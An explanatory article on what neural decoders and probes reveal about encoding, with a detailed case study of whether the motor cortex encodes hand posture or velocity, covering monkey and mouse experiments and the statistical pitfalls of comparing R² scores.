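# What decoder performance shows about what a system encodes

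## Decoders, probes and the several meanings of "encodes"

A decoder is a statistical model that predicts some quantity, such as the speed of a hand or the identity of a face, from the activity inside a brain or an artificial neural network. Neuroscientists use decoders to steer computer cursors and robotic arms, and to find out how a part of the brain relates to the outside world. Researchers who study artificial networks call the same tool a probe. When a decoder predicts well, researchers in both fields tend to conclude that the system "encodes" the quantity. That word covers several claims, and a decoder's success supports some of them much better than others.

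Decoding came into neuroscience partly through studies of the motor cortex, the brain area most directly tied to movement. *Understanding Information Processing in Human Brain by Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (2020) credits Fetz with first demonstrating, in 1969, that a monkey can learn to control a device with the activity of single motor-cortex cells. Researchers later turned from single cells to the information that many cells carry jointly. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, trace this shift through work by Georgopoulos and colleagues in 1986 and, in human brain scans, by Haxby and colleagues in 2001. Machine learning researchers developed the idea separately. According to Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, the first such studies date from 2015, when two groups trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic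 properties from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software. The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who worked on image networks and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system without disturbing it.

### Firing rates and activations

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Experimenters record a cell's spikes with a nearby electrode, count them in short windows of time, and divide each count by the window's length to get the cell's firing rate. These rates can be low. The tutorial *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* (Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) uses a recording of 164 neurons in monkey motor cortex with an average rate of 6.7 spikes per second, so a 50-millisecond window held about a third of a spike per cell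 on average. One cell in one window gives almost no information, which is a good reason to pool many cells and several windows.

An artificial network's counterpart to the firing rate is the activation. The network's units are arranged in layers, and each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from earlier units by a set of weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation. Researchers can read every activation exactly, whereas an electrode array samples a small fraction of the cells in a piece of cortex. The population is the set of neurons or units whose joint activity goes into a decoder.

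### How a decoder is built

A decoder is built from paired data from many moments or trials, each with the population's activity and the true value of the quantity to predict. In the motor-cortex recording, monkeys moved a handle that steered a cursor, and the quantity to predict was the cursor's velocity (its speed and direction). For each 50-millisecond window, Glaser and colleagues gave the decoder the activity of all 164 neurons in that window and in the 13 before it, or 2,296 numbers per prediction.

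The simplest decoder is linear, which means it multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products. Fitting, or training, the decoder means choosing the weights that bring its predictions closest to the true values. If the target is a category, the decoder compares the sum with a threshold and returns, for example, "cat" if the sum is above it and "dog" if it is below.

A decoder can give weight to a neuron that carries no information about the stimulus on its own. Suppose that a picture of a cat adds two spikes to neuron A, and that background fluctuations unrelated to the picture raise or lower A and B together. On two cat trials the counts for A and B are 7 and 5, then 12 and 10. On two dog trials they are 9 and 9, then 4 and 4. No threshold on A alone separates the animals, and B alone carries no information about which animal was shown. But A minus B is 2 on every cat trial and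 0 on every dog trial, so a decoder can separate them by giving B a weight of minus one, which cancels the shared noise. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) use a similar case in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* to warn against reading a decoder's weights as a map of where the information lies.

A model with thousands of weights can also fit chance patterns in its training data, and then it will score well on those data even if the activity contains no information about the target. So the researcher fits the decoder on part of the data and scores it only on the rest. Tenfold cross-validation repeats this ten times, holding out a different tenth of the data each time, and averages the scores. Anyone who tries several decoders and keeps the best needs another portion of data for the final score, because choosing a decoder by its test score is a way of fitting to the test data. In recordings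 over time, neighbouring windows resemble each other, so a random split would put near-copies of the training data into the test set. *Assessing and tuning brain decoders* (2016) recommends holding out whole blocks for this reason. It also found that cross-validated scores carry a large uncertainty, so small differences between them are unreliable.

The held-out data limit what can be concluded from a decoder's success. Suppose a decoder is trained to tell one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog, then tested on new recordings of responses to the same two photographs. It should succeed anywhere in the visual system, including the retina, because any two different images produce different patterns there. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that this kind of success "tells us almost nothing about the nature of the code". To learn whether a region separates cats from dogs as categories,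 the experimenter has to test the decoder on animals that were not in the training set.

### Accuracy, R² and chance

When a decoder predicts categories, the usual score is accuracy, the share of held-out cases it gets right. If half the pictures show cats and half show dogs, guessing would yield 50%, so an accuracy of 80% is an improvement. If nine out of ten show dogs, a rule that always answers "dog" reaches 90% without any recording.

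For continuous quantities such as velocity, the usual score is R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared deviations of the true values from their mean)

Suppose the true velocities along one axis are 1, 2, 3 and 4 cm/s. Their mean is 2.5, and the squared deviations from it add up to 5. Predictions of 1.5, 2, 3 and 3.5 have squared errors that add up to 0.5, so R² is 1 − 0.5/5 = 0.9. Predicting 2.5 every time gives an R² of zero. Predictions of 4, 3, 2 and 1 have a correlation of −1 with the true velocities, so their squared correlation is 1, but their R² is 1 − 20/5 = −3. R² calculated this way therefore differs from a squared correlation and can be negative on held-out data.

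The score depends on the decoder as well as on the population. Glaser and colleagues compared a linear decoder with a recurrent neural network, using the same neurons and behaviour for both decoders in each comparison. On the motor-cortex recording, the linear decoder reached an R² of 0.78 and the network 0.88. For the position of a rat, decoded from 46 neurons in its hippocampus, the linear decoder reached 0.35 and the network 0.62.

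A score also needs a baseline. Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8, which can't be called high or low without one. Chance is often too low a baseline. When Alain and Bengio put linear probes on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the error fell from 8% to 2% with random weights alone. A probe that is 98% accurate on the trained network would therefore be little evidence of what training had added. Researchers use control baselines, which are the scores a decoder reaches with shuffled or unrelated labels, with an untrained network, or with nuisance variables in place of the activity. Here, "decodable" means that a stated kind of decoder can predict the quantity from the activity better than a stated baseline, and "linearly decodable" means that a weighted sum of the activity is enough.

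### Encoding models run the other way

An encoding model predicts activity from external quantities. For example, it might predict how fast a neuron will fire given a particular picture or hand movement.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas regard the choice between a decoder and an encoding model as a technical matter if the aim is only to show that activity and quantity are related. Decoders have a statistical advantage because they can exploit noise that neurons share, as in the example of A and B. An encoding model that treats each neuron separately cannot do this. Because the decoder is tested on independent data, a mistaken assumption in it lowers the score instead of producing a false discovery.

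The direction of a model matters when the aim is to explain how the brain computes something. In vision, the image comes first and the cortical activity follows. An encoding model predicts the activity from the image, so it can serve as a hypothesis about the processing in between, and experimenters can test it against rival hypotheses on new images. A decoder that recovers the image from the activity works in the opposite direction, so it shows what the processing produced but not how. For movement, however, a decoder that predicts behaviour from brain activity follows the flow of information, and Kriegeskorte and Douglas accept that such a decoder can serve as a rough model of what the brain does downstream.

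Encoding models and decoders also differ in how much of the neural response they must explain. An encoding model is judged on all of a neuron's response except the noise, while a decoder of hand velocity is judged only on how well it predicts velocity. The decoder could therefore reach an R² of 0.95 on a population whose activity mostly varies with something else.

Encoding models also have weaknesses. A linear model that describes movement by its horizontal and vertical components predicts a neuron's activity just as well as one that uses the two diagonals, because each pair is a linear combination of the other. A good fit therefore doesn't show which pair the brain uses. Kriegeskorte and Douglas also describe a "single-model-significance fallacy", which is to treat a model's explaining some variance as evidence that it describes the computation. Because even bad models explain some variance,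 they recommend comparing several models by how much of the explainable variance each accounts for.

### Four claims in one word

In *Use and usability*, a joint review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) found no single meaning of "representation" that they all agreed on. They sort the meanings by whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is useful and in a usable format, and whether the system uses it. "The population encodes X" is ambiguous in much the same way. A security camera over the door of an office where Alice and Bob work can illustrate four different readings of the phrase.

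In the weakest sense of "encodes", the population's activity depends statistically on X. The camera's pixels take different values when Alice stands at the door than when Bob does, so someone who knew the pixel values could tell who was there better than by guessing. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) uses "encodes" only for this relation between the activity and X, which is defined without reference to a decoder.

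A stronger claim is that a simple decoder can read out X. No weighted sum of pixels will reliably tell Alice from Bob, because both move, turn their heads and arrive in different light. The pixels contain the information, but extracting it takes face-recognition software. Baker and colleagues similarly use the retina as their standard case of useful information in an unusable format. The change of format can be measured in artificial networks. Alain and Bengio fitted linear probes throughout ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, and the error fell from 99% at the pixels to 31% at the last block. The 99% figure exaggerates the contrast, because they kept the probes small by averaging each colour channel over the whole image, which left only three numbers at the input. But the error still fell from 77% to 51% between two deeper layers where the probes received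 1,024 numbers each. Later layers compute everything from earlier ones, so they cannot contain more information about the photograph, but they make that information easier for a linear probe to extract.

Simple readout can also fail because the dependence is weak. In thick fog, the pixels might shift the odds between Alice and Bob only from 50:50 to 55:45, and then even the best decoder won't reliably identify the person.

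A third claim is that the system uses the information. Suppose the camera only switches on a lamp when the average brightness drops. If Bob replaces Alice and the average brightness stays the same, the lamp behaves as before. If the same sensor is connected to a face-recognition lock that admits only Alice, the replacement determines whether the door opens. Any decoder that works from the pixels gets the same score in both installations, because the pixels are the same, but only the lock uses identity. Telling the two apart requires making a change and observing the output, which is why *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* defines use by the effect of such an intervention. The lock also shows that a system can use information that isn't easy to read out at the sensor, because its software extracts identity from the pixels afterwards.

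Finally, "encodes" may mean that the activity represents X. Inside the lock, the recognition software might end in a unit that switches on for Alice. The unit's function is to stand for her presence in whatever the lock does next, so it can be wrong. If Bob wears a good enough Alice mask, the unit misrepresents who is at the door. It is hard to see how the pixels behind the lamp could be wrong about Bob. Kriegeskorte and Douglas define the extra commitment by function, saying that a representation serves to convey the information to other parts of the brain. Others require less. *Readout Representation* (2025) defines a representation by what a given readout can recover from it, which makes representing and being decodable the same thing. Hu and colleagues likewise call information "represented" when it is decodable, whether or not anything downstream uses it. Researchers can therefore agree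 on every measurement and still disagree about whether a network represents something.

A good held-out score, well above a suitable baseline, is direct evidence of dependence, and if the decoder is linear, the score also bears on easy readout. A poor score is harder to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, lists "not encoded" among the conclusions that low probe accuracy cannot justify, since the probe may simply be too weak. It also rules out inferring from probe accuracy that a model uses a property, as the lamp and lock examples suggest. Differences between scores are also hard to interpret. During grasping, decoders recover a monkey's hand posture from its sensorimotor cortex better than they recover hand velocity, while studies of reaching usually report the reverse. It is not obvious in which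 of the four senses, if any, such a difference shows that the cortex encodes one quantity more than the other.

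## The posture-versus-velocity question in the motor cortex

A moving limb has both a velocity and a posture, the set of angles at its joints. When a monkey reaches for a target and keeps its hand there, the velocity rises and then falls to zero, while the posture changes during the reach and then stays fixed. A neuron that tracks velocity should therefore fire less once the hand stops, while one that tracks posture should hold its new firing rate for as long as the arm stays in place. The evidence for the contrast between reaching and grasping comes from models of single neurons as well as from decoders.

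### Reaching

Much of the evidence for velocity comes from centre-out reaching, in which a monkey moves its hand from the middle of a circle to one of eight targets around the edge. Earlier work had shown that a typical motor-cortex cell fires fastest for one direction of movement, called its preferred direction, and more slowly the further the movement turns away from it. Moran and Schwartz (1999), in *Motor cortical representation of speed and direction during reaching*, found that the cells also follow the hand's speed as it changes in the course of a reach, and they wrote one equation for both effects. Paninski, Fellows and colleagues (2004), in *Spatiotemporal Tuning of Motor Cortical Neurons for Hand Position and Velocity*, later fitted a simple version to their own recordings:

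firing rate = a + b × speed × cos(angle between the movement and the preferred direction)

If a cell has a = 10 spikes per second and b = 0.5, with speed in cm/s, then at 20 cm/s it fires 20 times per second for movement in its preferred direction, 10 times for movement at right angles to it, and not at all for movement in the opposite direction. The equation does not include the hand's position.

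The brain-machine interfaces that steer cursors and robotic arms use this. Their designers typically decode velocity and integrate it (add it up over time) to get a position. If the decoder returns 10 cm/s to the right for 50 milliseconds, the cursor moves half a centimetre to the right. Okorokova, Goodman and colleagues (2020) write in *Decoding hand kinematics from population responses in sensorimotor cortex during grasping* that velocity decoders for the arm generally do better than position decoders. They cite Wang and colleagues (2007) for recorded reaches and Kim and colleagues (2008) for live cursor control by people with tetraplegia.

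Centre-out reaching is a poor task for separating position from velocity, though. The hand always starts in the middle, so it reaches the right-hand target only by moving right, and its speed follows much the same profile every time. Paninski and colleagues therefore trained three monkeys to track a target that moved randomly over a screen, and found no significant correlation between position and velocity in the resulting movements. The equation above gave a significant fit for 99% of their 113 neurons, and an equivalent equation for position, with distance from the centre in place of speed, did so for 98%. Individual cells carried little information about position or velocity, and comparable amounts about each. The two signals differed in timing. For most cells the velocity signal came about 100 milliseconds before the movement, while position signals were spread over a wide range of leads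 and lags. Okorokova and colleagues cite this study and that of Wang and colleagues as evidence of a preference for velocity in the arm, but the results from Paninski and colleagues do not support that conclusion.

Researchers still design experiments around the same problem. In a 2025 conference abstract, Kashefi, Michaels and colleagues object that centre-out reaching confounds reach direction with limb posture at the target, so they had two macaques move between all possible pairs of five targets instead.

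### A free arm

If the task helps determine which quantity appears to matter, it makes sense to study movement without a set task. In *Relationship between Unconstrained Arm Movements and Single-Neuron Firing*, Aflalo and Graziano (2007) recorded 64 motor-cortex neurons in two untrained monkeys that moved one arm as they liked. The monkeys reached for fruit, brought it to their mouths, scratched themselves and explored the chair. Every 14 milliseconds, infrared markers gave the position of the hand and eight measures of arm posture, from the elevation of the shoulder to the opening of the grip. Aflalo and Graziano divided the record into separate movements at the moments when the hand was slowest. They used encoding models, so each R² is the share of the variance in a neuron's firing that a model explains.

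They reproduced the classic results by analysing the data in the classic way. When they averaged hundreds of movements into one speed profile and one firing-rate profile per neuron, speed accounted for 71% of the variance in the averaged rate, compared with 1% without the averaging. Direction tuning accounted for 42% of the variance among movements of 6 to 15 cm that began inside a small central region, roughly like centre-out reaches. Over the whole range of movements it accounted for 8%, or 13% if the model let the preferred direction rotate with the starting position of the arm. The hand's final position accounted for 22%, and the arm's final posture accounted for the most, at 36%.

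Aflalo and Graziano suggest, as a speculation, that the neurons reflect how monkeys use their arms. A monkey often keeps its arm in roughly one posture while making small adjustments in direction, so direction would dominate within a small region of space and posture over the larger workspace. Whether or not they are right, the R² for direction is not a fixed property of the cells, because the same neurons gave 0.42 or 0.08 depending on which movements were analyzed.

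The posture model was also more flexible, with 18 free parameters against four for simple direction tuning. Aflalo and Graziano corrected R² for the number of parameters and checked that a simulated neuron tuned only to direction got a low posture score. A harder problem for a posture account is that many neurons went quiet when the arm was still between movements, although the arm still had a posture. They excluded these periods, partly because they could not tell a relaxed or braced arm from one that the monkey was actively holding in place. Their model also relates the average firing rate during a movement to the posture at its end, not the moment-to-moment firing rate to the changing joint angles.

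The companion study, Aflalo and Graziano's *Partial tuning of motor cortex neurons to final posture in a free-moving paradigm* (2006), compared the arm postures that neurons preferred with those produced by electrically stimulating the same sites in the motor cortex. The postures matched significantly, but most of the variance in the neurons' activity remained unexplained.

### Single neurons during grasping

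The studies above mainly concern the shoulder and elbow. In *Postural Representations of the Hand in the Primate Sensorimotor Cortex*, Goodman, Tabot and colleagues (2019) studied the hand. They recorded from the sensorimotor cortex, which consists of the motor cortex and, just behind it, the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the skin, muscles and joints. As monkeys grasped a variety of objects, neurons in both areas tended to follow the changing posture of many joints at once, whereas during reaching, neurons follow the velocity and speed of the arm.

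Goodman's doctoral dissertation, *Representations of the Hand in Primate Sensorimotor Cortex* (2018), describes the analysis in detail. The model predicts a neuron's firing rate from a weighted sum of the joint angles and joint velocities at one moment, passed through a function that keeps the predicted rate positive. The fitting procedure penalises large weights, so joints that contribute little drop out. Goodman scored the model with a pseudo-R², the counterpart of R² for spike counts, and analysed the 247 of 354 neurons with a score of at least 0.05. Of these, 166 were in the motor cortex and 81 were in areas 3a and 2, two somatosensory areas that respond to the position and movement of the limbs.

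A typical neuron followed about eight joints, so it must have followed joints in several fingers. Because the fingers tend to move together, a neuron that followed only one joint might appear to follow many. Goodman tested for this by simulating 162 noisy neurons that each followed the angle or velocity of a single joint. The method recovered a single joint for more than 70% of them.

To compare posture with velocity, Goodman fitted each neuron with angles alone, with velocities alone, and with both. The angle models did better on average in every area, with p-values below one in a million. Models with both did better still, so velocity added something that posture did not supply. The next step was to measure how much each quantity explains that the other cannot:

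share unique to posture = (score with both − score with velocity alone) ÷ (1 − score with velocity alone)

Suppose a neuron's score is 0.20 with posture alone, 0.12 with velocity alone and 0.22 with both. Adding posture to velocity raises the score by 0.10 out of a possible 0.88, so the share unique to posture is about 11%. Adding velocity to posture raises it by 0.02 out of a possible 0.80, so the share unique to velocity is 2.5%. Across the recorded neurons, posture had the larger unique share in all four cortical areas.

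A model that favoured posture regardless of the data would give the same result. Goodman therefore ran an identical analysis on recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys making centre-out reaches, and it favoured velocity for most of those neurons. This is the best evidence in the dissertation that arm and hand differ, because it rules out the method of analysis as the explanation. The difference could still come from the task, since the reaches were eight stereotyped movements that tie position to velocity, while the grasps were 35 different hand shapes.

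Saleh and colleagues (2010, 2012) had earlier studied grasping and reached the opposite conclusion, that hand neurons in the motor cortex followed a mixture of posture and movement, with a preference for movement. Their analysis differed from Goodman's in three ways. It included joint angles and velocities at several time offsets, used the neuron's own recent spikes as predictors, and counted the neurons with a significant weight for each quantity instead of comparing how well the models fitted. Goodman tried these choices on the grasping data. Using several offsets and recent spikes together weakened the preference for posture without removing it. Counting neurons, with several offsets but no recent spikes, left a slight preference for posture. Only all three choices together produced a preference for movement.

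Goodman has a good reason for leaving out the recent spikes. Posture changes slowly, so a neuron that follows posture will have been firing at a similar rate a fifth of a second ago. A model that includes the neuron's past firing can therefore attribute posture's effect to that firing. The fitted effects of past spikes also lasted hundreds of milliseconds, whereas one spike plausibly affects the next for only tens of milliseconds. Still, the episode shows that a neuron's apparent preference depends partly on what else the model contains.

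In some sessions, an experimenter moved a monkey's fingers while its hand was passive, and neurons in both the motor cortex and the somatosensory areas again favoured posture. This counts against the idea that the preference comes only from commands to the muscles. However, the sample was small, and the experimenter's touch was an uncontrolled stimulus.

### Decoding the grasping hand

Okorokova and colleagues used decoders to test whether the motor cortex encodes the hand's posture or its velocity. Two macaques, one of which received implants twice, grasped 35 objects that varied in size, shape and orientation. A robotic arm presented each object, and the monkey had to grip it firmly enough to pull it off a weak magnet as the robot withdrew. The monkey had to keep its elbow on an armrest, and if a light sensor detected that the arm had lifted, the trial ended without a reward. Nearly all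 of the movement therefore came from the wrist and fingers. Cameras tracked 30 reflective markers, and the researchers used these to calculate 22 joint angles for one monkey and 30 for the other. They then smoothed the angles and computed angular velocities from them. They analysed only the period before contact, while the hand was taking on the object's shape.

The main decoder was a Kalman filter. At each time step, it makes one estimate of a joint angle from the previous angle and how the joint usually moves, and another from the current neural activity. It then averages the two, giving more weight to the more reliable one. If the estimate from the previous angle is 30° with an error variance of 4, and the estimate from neural activity is 36° with a variance of 12, the first gets three times the weight and the result is 31.5°. The filter decodes angular velocity in the same way.

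Because joints move smoothly, such a filter might score well from the first estimate alone. To check, the researchers shifted the spikes in time within each trial without changing their number. The filter then performed poorly, so the neural activity had been contributing to its performance.

The filter was trained on 80% of the trials, with 10% used to choose its settings and 10% for the final score. Using activity at several time offsets, it reached an average R² across joints of 0.52 from 44 motor-cortex neurons in the first monkey. In the second monkey, it reached 0.43 from 36 motor-cortex neurons and 0.39 from 37 somatosensory neurons. Eight other decoders, some of them nonlinear, performed about as well. Joints with a larger range of motion were easier to decode, with a correlation of about 0.5 between range and score. This suggests that a score depends on the statistics of the variable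 being decoded as well as on the cortex.

When comparing posture and velocity, the researchers restricted the decoder to one time offset, because a multi-lag decoder, which receives activity from several moments, can convert one quantity into the other. Suppose a population carries only a joint's velocity, which is 20, 30 and 10 degrees per second over three successive 30-millisecond steps. Adding these and multiplying by 0.03 seconds gives a change in angle of 1.8°, so a decoder that receives all three moments can recover changes in posture from velocity alone. Similarly, if a population carries only the angle, and the angle goes from 30° to 33° in 30 milliseconds, dividing the difference by the time gives a velocity of 100 degrees per second. A single-lag decoder cannot make these calculations from its input. With a Kalman filter, the restriction does not fully exclude the influence of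 earlier activity, because the filter carries its previous estimate forward.

Okorokova and colleagues chose the best single offset for posture and for velocity separately, so that neither suffered from the other's timing. Posture came out ahead in all three comparisons:

| Monkey and area | Z (Wilcoxon signed-rank test) | p |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey, motor cortex | 2.91 | 0.004 |
| Second monkey, motor cortex | 2.01 | 0.044 |
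| Second monkey, somatosensory cortex | 3.42 | 0.0006 |

The test compares the posture and velocity scores for each joint, so it indicates how consistently posture did better across joints but not by how much. The text gives no average R² for either quantity. The test also treats the joints as separate observations, but seven or eight patterns of joint movement accounted for 95% of the variance in how these monkeys moved their hands. The 22 or 30 joints therefore amount to far fewer independent cases, and a p-value of 0.044 is weak evidence on its own.

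The paper is also inconsistent about how many neurons the comparison used. The text gives 20 units from each area, the caption of the corresponding plot gives 36, and the main text does not reconcile the two. If the posture and velocity decoders received the same neurons, as the design implies, the direction of the result does not depend on which number is right. The size of the scores does, because decoders generally improve with more neurons, so the discrepancy matters when comparing these scores with those from another study.

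With multi-lag decoders, the gap between posture and velocity shrank, as one would expect if the decoders were converting between the two. Okorokova and colleagues also cite Carmena and colleagues (2003), whose multi-lag decoders sometimes recovered position better than velocity even for the arm. The usual contrast between arm and hand is therefore partly due to differences between decoders, and a fair comparison has to use the same number of time offsets for both.

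### From "better decoded" to "preferentially encoded"

Okorokova and colleagues ask whether neurons "preferentially encode postures or movements during grasp", and they answer by comparing how accurately a decoder reconstructs each. A particular kind of filter predicted joint angles on held-out trials with a higher R² than it predicted joint velocities. In the discussion, they describe this result as a "postural preference" that implies a difference between how the cortex represents the arm and the hand. They thereby move from a result about decoding accuracy to a claim about encoding, that the neurons' activity depends more on posture than on velocity.

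The decoding result alone does not establish that, and Goodman's single-neuron models are better suited to establishing it. Their posture and velocity versions both predict the spikes of one neuron, so the two scores are shares of the same total. The two decoders predict different quantities, and posture may be easier to predict, for reasons given in the next section. The neuron models also show how much each quantity explains once the other is known, which separate decoder scores cannot.

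The decoders add evidence about the neurons as a group. They recovered the individual angles of most of the joints on single trials, using a few dozen neurons and a linear method. This was not obviously possible if a typical neuron's activity tracks eight joints at once. The result matters for building a prosthetic hand, although Okorokova and colleagues decoded recorded data and did not test live control.

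The agreement between the two analyses is some evidence, but weaker than two independent confirmations would be, because Goodman, Hatsopoulos and Bensmaia co-wrote both papers and both analyses use grasps of 35 objects.

A comparison within the motor cortex shows why conclusions drawn from decoder performance need care. The rear part of the primary motor cortex has more cells that connect directly to the neurons driving the muscles, and anatomists regard these cells as critical for skilled use of the hand. Okorokova and colleagues expected better decoding there but found it in the front part (p = 0.033). They suggested that grasping may be too habitual to need the direct connections, and that a more demanding hand movement might have reversed the result. They did not conclude that the rear part matters less for the hand.

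If arm and hand do differ, there are two proposals for why. Okorokova and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from mechanics. The arm has to carry the weight of the forearm and hand, so inertia plays a larger part in moving it than in moving a finger. Goodman raises the same possibility but concedes that it is unclear how more inertia would lead neurons to follow velocity. (The later discussion of confounds covers a more specific account, in which velocity tuning arises from muscle activity.) The other proposal is that the difference comes from function, since the arm carries the hand to a location while the hand, in grasping, takes on a shape. A signal about the hand's shape would also help an animal recognise an object by feel, which requires combining finger position with touch.

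These experiments have not directly tested either proposal, and a sharp division between a velocity-coding arm and a posture-coding hand may be too simple. Albert, Hadjiosif and colleagues (2020), in *Postural control of arm and fingers through integration of movement commands*, found that for both the arm and the fingers, the commands that hold a limb in place depend on the sum over time of the commands that moved it there. Such a system needs both velocity and posture signals for the arm and for the hand.

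### Joint angles in the mouse

Experiments that switch a piece of cortex off and on are easier to do in mice than in monkeys. Grier, Salimian and Kaufman (2026), in *Mouse sensorimotor cortex reflects complex kinematic details during reaching and grasping*, trained mice to reach for a drop of water at whichever of two spouts a tone indicated. Two high-speed cameras tracked 15 points on the forelimb, which yielded 24 joint angles, 17 within the paw and seven for the shoulder, elbow and wrist. In five mice, the researchers recorded activity in the forelimb areas of the motor and somatosensory cortex with a microscope that detects calcium, which enters neurons when they fire.

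A linear decoder using 100 cells from the motor cortex predicted all 24 angles better than chance on held-out trials, and decoding from the somatosensory cortex was about as accurate. The angles of the shoulder, elbow and wrist were easier to decode than those within the paw. Grier and colleagues give several possible reasons for this difference, including the smaller variance of the paw angles and errors in tracking small fingertips, so they do not conclude that the cortex preferentially encodes those three joints.

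Decoding 24 angles successfully does not imply 24 separate pieces of information. If a mouse always spreads its digits as it extends its elbow, a decoder that has information only about the elbow will predict the digits too. To test for this, Grier and colleagues predicted the paw angles from the angles higher up the limb, subtracted the predictions, and decoded the residuals. They repeated this in the other direction, and again after removing whatever varied with the paw's distance from the spout. Each step removed much of the variation in the movements, but the decoders could still predict part of what was left. They could also predict how individual reaches to one spout differed from each other. The results make it unlikely that the decoders relied only on the direction of the reach or on a general link between arm and paw. They do not show that every joint has its own signal, since the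 digits still varied with each other.

To test whether the task required the motor cortex, Grier and colleagues also silenced the forelimb motor area in two more mice, using light to activate inhibitory neurons. The mice touched the spout within three seconds on 86.5% of normal trials and 5.1% of silenced trials. They often still began the movement when the area was silenced. One mouse lifted its paw on 55% of silenced trials and the other on 34%, compared with about 90% normally. The reach then stalled as the paw extended towards the spout.

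So the motor cortex was necessary for completing the reach. The experiment does not show that the mouse used the joint-angle signals that the decoders found, because silencing removed those signals along with all the area's other activity. Grier and colleagues leave open the possibility that lower brain areas control the joints while the cortex keeps the details for learning or correcting errors.

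The mouse data cannot settle whether neurons in the motor cortex encode posture or velocity. Calcium rises when a neuron fires and then falls slowly. Grier and colleagues estimated firing using a model with a decay time of 300 to 800 milliseconds, but the part of each reach they decoded lasted only 500 milliseconds. A signal that decays this slowly adds up recent firing, much as integration turns velocity into position. A cell that fired in proportion to a joint's velocity could therefore produce a calcium signal that resembles the joint's angle. Estimating spike timing from the signal reduces this problem but does not remove it. Their decoders could predict joint velocities as well as joint angles, and they state that the slow signals limited their ability to tell which the neurons encode more linearly.

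## Why scores for two quantities cannot be compared directly

In the grasping results, a decoder recovers posture with a higher R² than velocity from the same neurons. That difference alone does not show that the neurons encode posture more, because the two scores are shares of different totals. The posture score is a share of the variance in a joint's angle, and the velocity score is a share of the variance in its angular velocity. One may be easier to recover than the other, even from neurons that encode both quantities in the same way. It is easy to assume that the scores share a scale because R² has no units and never exceeds 1.

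### One posture signal, several velocity scores

Suppose that a joint swings back and forth f times per second, so that its posture is sin(2πft), and that a neural signal follows the posture with some random noise:

signal = sin(2πft) + noise, with a noise variance of 0.05

By construction, the signal carries only posture, and the noise is independent from one sample to the next. A sine wave has a variance of 0.5, and the noise raises the signal's variance to 0.55. The best decoder given one sample therefore reaches an R² for posture of 0.5 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.91.

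The joint's velocity is 2πf cos(2πft). In each cycle the joint passes through every angle twice, at the same speed but in opposite directions, so the sign of the velocity cannot be determined from a single sample. The R² for velocity is zero, and a nonlinear decoder would do no better.

When the decoder receives two samples 50 milliseconds apart, it can predict posture and velocity midway between them. For velocity, it subtracts the earlier sample from the later one. Movement contributes a variance of 2 sin²(πf × 0.05) to the difference, and the noise in the two samples contributes 0.1. At 1 Hz (one swing per second), the movement variance is 0.049, so R² is 0.049 ÷ 0.149, or 0.33. At 3 Hz, the joint travels further in 50 milliseconds while the noise stays the same, so the movement variance is 0.412 and R² is 0.80. For posture, the decoder averages the two samples, which makes its prediction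 slightly more accurate.

| Decoder's input | Posture, 1 Hz | Velocity, 1 Hz | Posture, 3 Hz | Velocity, 3 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Two samples, 50 ms apart | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The neural code is the same in every entry of the table, but the velocity score changes with the speed of the movement and the number of samples. If we treated the scores as amounts of encoding, we would conclude that the population encodes velocity not at all, modestly, or almost as well as posture, depending on which entry we read.

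Recovering posture from velocity presents different problems from recovering velocity from posture. A population that carries only velocity has the same activity whether a finger rests at 20° or at 60°, so a decoder can generally recover posture only by starting from a known angle and adding up the changes. (A steady oscillation is an exception, because the angle can be inferred from its rhythm.) Any error in the starting angle persists in every later estimate, and each velocity reading adds its own error. If the reading errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 20 degrees per second, and readings come every 50 milliseconds, each step adds an error of about 1°. The total grows with the square root of the number of steps, to about 4.5° after one second and 14° after ten.

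These difficulties were probably minor in the grasping experiments. The hand started from much the same posture on every trial, and the monkeys took between 0.5 and 0.9 seconds on average from first movement to contact. A decoder that received velocity signals from several moments could have estimated posture fairly well.

### Range of motion

If the joint in the example swings half as far, the variance of its posture falls from 0.5 to 0.125. The one-sample R² for posture then drops from 0.91 to 0.71, even though the signal still changes by the same amount per degree and the noise is the same.

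Okorokova and colleagues observed a dependence of this kind across the joints of the hand. Range and score had a correlation of 0.5 in the motor cortex and 0.46 in the somatosensory cortex, so range accounted for about a quarter and a fifth of the differences between joints, respectively. The correlations were 0.74 and 0.88 within the wrist, but close to zero among the outermost finger joints. These figures compare joints with one another, so they don't show how much range affects the score for posture relative to the score for velocity. The correlations could also arise if the cortex devotes more of its activity to the joints that move most.

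In an earlier version of the paper, Okorokova and colleagues decoded patterns of joints that move together. R² was much lower for patterns beyond the three with the most variance. When they measured the typical error as a percentage of each pattern's range, this difference disappeared. But a low error is easy to achieve on that measure. If a variable's range spans six standard deviations, a decoder that always returns the mean has an error of only 17%. So the similar percentage errors are weak evidence that the neurons carry the small patterns as well as the large ones.

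### Tracking noise and smoothing

The researchers calculated velocity from camera measurements of position, which magnifies tracking errors. Suppose that a joint's angle has a standard deviation of 10° as it swings at 1 Hz, and that cameras record it at 100 frames per second, with an independent error of 0.5° in each frame. This error accounts for only 0.25% of the variance in measured posture. But calculating velocity by subtracting successive frames and dividing by 0.01 seconds produces an error of 71° per second, larger than the true velocity's standard deviation of 63° per second. Even a perfect decoder of the true movement would then score at most 0.44 for measured velocity, but could score above 0.99 for posture. This example exaggerates the problem because real tracking errors often persist from frame to frame and partly cancel in the subtraction.

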